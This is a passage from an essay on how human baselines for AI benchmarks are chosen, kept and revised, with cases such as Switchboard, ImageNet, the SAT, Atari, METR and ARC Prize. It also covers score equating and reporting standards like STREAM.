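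| ARC-AGI-3, second-best player | ARC Prize | To show efficient human play | Partly: some players were lucky | Median player, April 2026 | About half a point at the time |
| Contractors' working time | METR | A scale that longer tasks can extend | Partly: few long tasks have measured times | New set of tasks, January 2026 | GPT-4's horizon down 57%, GPT-5's up 55% |
| Developers without AI | METR | Direct measure of AI's help | Yes: many refuse to work without it | Older AI model, November 2026 | Total uplift no longer measured |
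| AlpacaEval, text-davinci-003 | Its developers | Cheap, fixed set of answers | Yes: newer models nearly always won | GPT-4 Turbo | Lower win rates, clearer gaps at the top |
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI | Presumably, a time before ChatGPT | Not for measuring AI's total effect | None | More uplift than against recent models |
| Pace of 2018 to 2024 | Anthropic | Ordinary rate of progress | Partly: the average includes slow years | Fastest earlier pace without much AI help | Threshold harder to reach |
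| Average human driver | Waymo | To measure change on the roads | No | More cities, weighting by location | 82% fewer injury crashes instead of 76% |

All these baselines suited their original purpose except the February bar exam chart, which never represented an ordinary class of law graduates. A revision usually mattered most when the AI was close to the baseline. ARC Prize's change added half a point while models were failing nearly every level, but a two-point difference in the human error rate on Switchboard determined whether machines had caught up with people.

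### Comparability and cost

The usual argument for keeping an old baseline is that it keeps results from different years comparable. This is true when the baseline is part of the score. Every SAT score depended on the 1941 group, and every human-normalized Atari score depends on the tester, so a new reference changes all the numbers. But old scores can be converted, as the College Board did. Comparability therefore explains why people hesitated to change these baselines, but it is less convincing as a reason for the delay.

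The need to keep scores comparable over time doesn't explain why the human baselines for Switchboard and ImageNet persisted. Researchers published the machines' error rates directly, so replacing the human error rates of 4 percent and 5.1 percent would not have changed those results or broken a trend line. Some evaluators also accept a break when they want a better scale. AlpacaEval's developers changed the model that others are compared against, and Epoch AI changed the method behind its index, although scores from before and after no longer matched.

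New human data can be expensive. Many of the AI benchmark users interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) named the cost of human annotation as a significant deterrent. Cost is a convincing explanation for why METR relies on estimated times for its longest tasks, and why there is no newer laboratory trial as large as Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million.

But several old baselines would have been cheap to replace. Microsoft got a new human error rate for Switchboard by adding the recordings to a batch of work it was already sending out. The original Atari tester needed at most about 180 hours for all 49 games, counting two hours of practice and 20 five-minute rounds per game. At $50 an hour, a second tester would cost about $9,000. The College Board didn't have to recruit anyone, since more than a million students sat the SAT every year.

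### Copying, and who is responsible

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. They reran the rivals under the same conditions as their own model in only 8. Language models extracted these figures and no human has checked them, although a program confirmed that the supporting quotations exist. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because an outsider may not be able to run a rival's model.

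Researchers copy human scores in the same way as those AI model scores, and they have many opportunities to do so because a few tests are so widely used. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) looked at language datasets whose first results dated from 2018. The most popular 22 percent appeared in as many papers as all the rest together. A poor human score that comes with a popular dataset can therefore be repeated in many papers.

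Copying explains why the 4 percent human word error rate on Switchboard stayed in use after it had served its purpose, and why papers disagree about where the Atari scores came from, but not why so few people checked these figures. One likely reason is that nobody was responsible for them. An organisation that runs both the test and the baseline can revise them quickly. ARC Prize changed its human baseline about a month after launching ARC-AGI-3, and METR revised its tasks ten months after introducing the time horizon.

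The SAT is a counterexample to this explanation. The College Board controlled the test, the scale and the data, yet it kept the 1941 reference group until 1995. An organization with that control can revise a baseline but may still decide against it.

### Rules and interests

A baseline can also persist because a rule names it. OpenAI's evaluators have to consider the tools of 2021 until the company changes its framework. Companies can rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did when it repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research in 2026. Organisations that rely on someone else's baseline can adapt too, as the US college sports body did when it raised its minimum SAT score to match the test's new scale. A statute is harder to amend. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act avoids some of this difficulty by requiring "careful and competent" driving without setting a numerical standard, so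 officials can raise their expectations without a new law.

The people who report results may also prefer an easy baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard numerical methods used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning method with a slow, very accurate standard one, although the standard method also runs faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient standard method when much better ones existed.

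McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They concentrated on highly cited papers with fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Their review also can't show that researchers chose weak baselines on purpose, since picking the best numerical method takes expertise that a machine-learning researcher may lack. One possible motive, which Türkoğlu offers only as a conjecture, is that a careful comparison uses computing power that could have gone into a better model.

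Interests can also favor a harder baseline. Microsoft's claim of parity gave its rival IBM a reason to measure human transcribers more carefully, and IBM's own machine failed to reach the resulting baseline. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, so it had little to gain from an easier human baseline, but it still changed its baseline from the second-best player to the median player. Interests seem to explain which baseline someone puts in a headline better than they explain how long that baseline lasts.

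### When to keep a baseline

An old baseline is justified if somebody has checked that it suits its present purpose. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools is suitable for measuring how much AI as a whole has increased a danger. The Atari tester is a suitable baseline for comparing two programs on one game, but not for calling one of them superhuman. The textbook that still gives 5.1 percent as the error of "a trained human" on ImageNet shows neglect, because a better study with five people had been available for six years.

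The SAT is harder to classify. The College Board's advisers considered a change in 1961 and gave reasons against it, so nobody simply forgot about the 1941 group. Their reasons got weaker as the average fell and more people misread the scores, and the College Board should have reconsidered them by the 1980s.

A sensible time to check a baseline is before the AI's score enters the range that other reasonable baselines would give. On Switchboard that range was roughly 4 to 6 percent, and machines reached it in 2016. On ARC-AGI-1 it ran from the crowd workers' 64 percent to the testers' 98 percent, and o3 scored between the two. ARC Prize revised the ARC-AGI-3 baseline early enough, when models scored below 1 percent and no claim depended on which baseline was used. Three months later, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent, the same revision could have seemed to favour one company.

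Deciding on the rules for revision in advance would reduce such suspicions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, recommend that designers set out from the start how they will revise, expand or retire a test. They studied 60 language benchmarks and called one saturated when its top five models were too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone had reached. By their index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks kept them secret, too few to draw a conclusion.

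Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition because a test may still separate models after all of them have passed human level. GPQA Diamond did so for a while, as models' scores rose from the experts' 70 percent to above 90 percent. Evaluators therefore need a rule for replacing the human baseline that is separate from the rule for retiring questions.

### Four ways to revise

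The simplest revision is to relabel the baseline. For example, "human level" on an Atari chart can become "one tester after two hours' practice", and GPT-4's "top 10 percent of test-takers" can become "top 10 percent of February candidates in Illinois". Relabeling leaves scores and trend lines unchanged, but people may ignore the new label, just as many SAT users kept assuming that 500 was the average.

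Measuring people again gives a better baseline. It moves the human line on a chart of the AI's raw scores without changing the AI's trend, but researchers who report scores as a ratio to human performance have to recalculate every earlier result. Changing one thing at a time also helps, though Shankar and colleagues didn't do this on ImageNet.

Reporting old and new results side by side shows how much of a change comes from the revision. METR published both the old and new time horizons for several models, so readers could see that GPT-5's horizon grew because of the revision and not because the model had changed. Evaluators can still track the trend as long as enough models have results on both scales. This requires rerunning old models, which evaluators can't do if the developer has withdrawn them.

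Equating goes further and converts scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. Without it, a three-point rise in the average on a 40-question test could mean that the students are better or that the questions are easier. NCME's *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025), a teaching module for test makers, describes this problem. In *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms* (1955), Levine considered two versions equated when a single group of people would have the same mean and standard deviation on both.

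To achieve this, Pearson's *Formula for Equating* treats scores as equivalent when they lie the same number of standard deviations from their means. If x is a score on the new version and y the equivalent score on the old one,

(y − mean of old) / SD of old = (x − mean of new) / SD of new

which gives

y = mean of old + (SD of old / SD of new) × (x − mean of new)

Suppose ten AI models take both versions of a benchmark. They average 80 on the old one with a standard deviation of 8, and 60 on the new, harder one with a standard deviation of 12. A later model takes only the new version and scores 75. Its equivalent on the old version is

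80 + (8 / 12) × (75 − 60) = 90

If the developer's previous model had scored 88 on the old version, the raw scores would suggest a fall of 13 points. The equated scores would show a gain of 2, and the trend line would continue across the two versions.

The example works because the same models took both versions. *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that if different groups take the two versions, the statistician needs some questions in common to separate the difficulty of the test from the ability of the group. The linear formula can also produce impossible scores near the top of a scale. On a 100-point test, a score of 95 on the new version would become 103.

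*Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) points out that equated scores can also depend on the group that took the test. This matters a lot when there is a human baseline. If people averaged 85 on the old version, the formula gives them 67.5 on the new one, but that estimate is accurate only if the changes made the test harder for people in the same way as for the ten models. An evaluator can't know that without testing people again.

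A new version may also measure something different. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the scores of six AI systems on both. On a log-odds scale, the slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 0.98, so they appeared to change at nearly the same rate. The slope was 1.31 with ordinary percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can therefore change how fast progress seems after the switch. The paper estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from equal rates of change would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, and recommends choosing a panel of such systems in advance, from different developers and with a wide range of scores.

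*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) extends equating to many tests at once. It places all the models on one scale of ability, as Epoch AI's index does. This preserves a long trend even as tests are added and dropped. But a single scale ranks the models in the same order for every task, so the paper adds an optional correction for models that are unusually good or bad at some tasks.

### The whole world as the reference population

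Equating preserves old comparisons, but it can't show which people AI should be compared with. Romero and colleagues propose everyone alive. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If B is 10, a question that 10 percent of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1 percent can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1 percent can answer is at level 3. Part of their analysis uses an older formula, L = log_B(√B / p), which puts the 1 percent question at 2.5, so anyone who quotes a level should state the formula.

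Levels are attractive because each one applies to a single question rather than a whole test. When researchers replace a saturated benchmark, its human average becomes useless, but they can assign levels to the new questions on the same scale.

Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start with results from schoolchildren in international studies, British adults aged 40 to 69 and online test-takers, many of them American students. They give a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the people tested, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the world's population.

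In a check of the method on a smaller problem, the language model was given a subgroup's success rate and had to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when the subgroup's own rate was used as the estimate.

The estimates did worse on TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science in schools. Their correlation with the true rates was between 0.53 and 0.71, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The comparison is rough because the two figures are averages of different kinds, but it suggests that the adjustment made the order of difficulty less accurate. The correlation also varied by country. It was about 0.59 in a cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in another with Singapore, Finland,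 Egypt and Indonesia.

Romero and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the model's training data grows. They may be right, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

Extrapolating from a test sample to the world is also a much larger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to the sample it belongs to, and there is no true answer to check the result against. The language models' estimates also differ from each other. On ICAR, one model's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' results by 17 points on average, and another's by 34.

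Errors matter most for hard questions, because the scale is logarithmic. Overestimating the rate by three percentage points barely changes the level when the true rate is 60 percent (from 0.22 to 0.20), but lowers it from 2 to 1.4 when the true rate is 1 percent. This is a serious weakness, because hard questions are the ones that could show how far AI exceeds most people.

The world's population is also an odd standard for some purposes. It includes babies and people with dementia, and the paper acknowledges that AI may match it more easily than healthy, educated adults. The levels could still usefully describe difficulty, but for now they are language models' estimates about people, not measurements. Testing even a few dozen of the questions on representative samples in several distant countries would show whether the estimates are accurate.

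### Adults who finished secondary school

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, takes the more conventional approach of testing people directly. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). This is meant to cover a wide range of people but exclude those who have not yet developed the knowledge and skills that many real tasks require. People and AI would get the same instructions and tools.

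The choice of education level could decide the verdict. Suppose a system outperforms 45 percent of adults who finished secondary school and 90 percent of those who didn't. If 80 percent of adults finished, the system outperforms

0.80 × 45 + 0.20 × 90 = 54 percent

of all adults. It is below the median of the proposed group but above the median of the adult population. The paper doesn't say which country or countries the sample should represent, and the share of adults who finish school differs between them. It also changes over time, much as the SAT's test-takers did, so evaluators would have to state the place and year and repeat the study now and then.

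The proposal would report a percentile for each of ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. This is better than a single average, which could hide a serious weakness. One example profile is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten, which the paper describes as able to match almost anyone in the sample. Like MMLU's imagined expert, this profile may not match any real person, because few people would be in the top 1 percent for all ten abilities. A system could therefore fall short of it and still have a better set of scores than everyone tested.

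High percentiles also require a large sample. With 100 people, only one is above the 99th percentile, so the result depends on who that person is. With 1,000 people, there are ten. Recruiting that many adults for ten sets of tests would be expensive, but it would produce a measurement, and this is the better of the two proposals for most claims about "human level". Claims about lawyers, virologists or other specialists would still need separate reference groups.

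### Giving reasons for the baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge to explain their choice of reference population, including the time and tools that human experts had and how they were motivated. It doesn't prescribe which population to use.

Under the standard, developers without a human baseline have to explain why they lack one, and most good explanations are expected to be of two kinds. A human baseline may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, for example if the task involves making a banned substance. Or it may be uninformative, because the task is trivial for people or earlier models have already far surpassed the experts. Developers then need another reference point. A company with a weaker model can show that a leading model scores higher, and other developers can ask a panel of experts which scores would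 be worrying.

STREAM warns that comparisons with other models can cause "ratcheting", where small steps add up, as they can when safety thresholds use a moving baseline. Human performance changes much less, which is a good reason to keep an old human baseline in this field even after models have passed it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) helped write the standard and, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the chart showed a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the others. But on one test the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini, so that comparison favors Gemini.

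The same test, which covers problems in virology experiments, shows that changing the version can hide differences between models. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o1 and o3 models both scored 59 percent. When the test's developers asked for all the correct answers instead, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44. Because the first two scores were identical, no equating formula could have recovered that difference from them.

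STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a poor baseline as long as the description is complete. But a complete description would have helped in several of the older cases. If a similar standard had required Lippmann to state how many people produced the 4 percent figure on Switchboard and how they worked, later researchers could have judged whether it was still a fair comparison.
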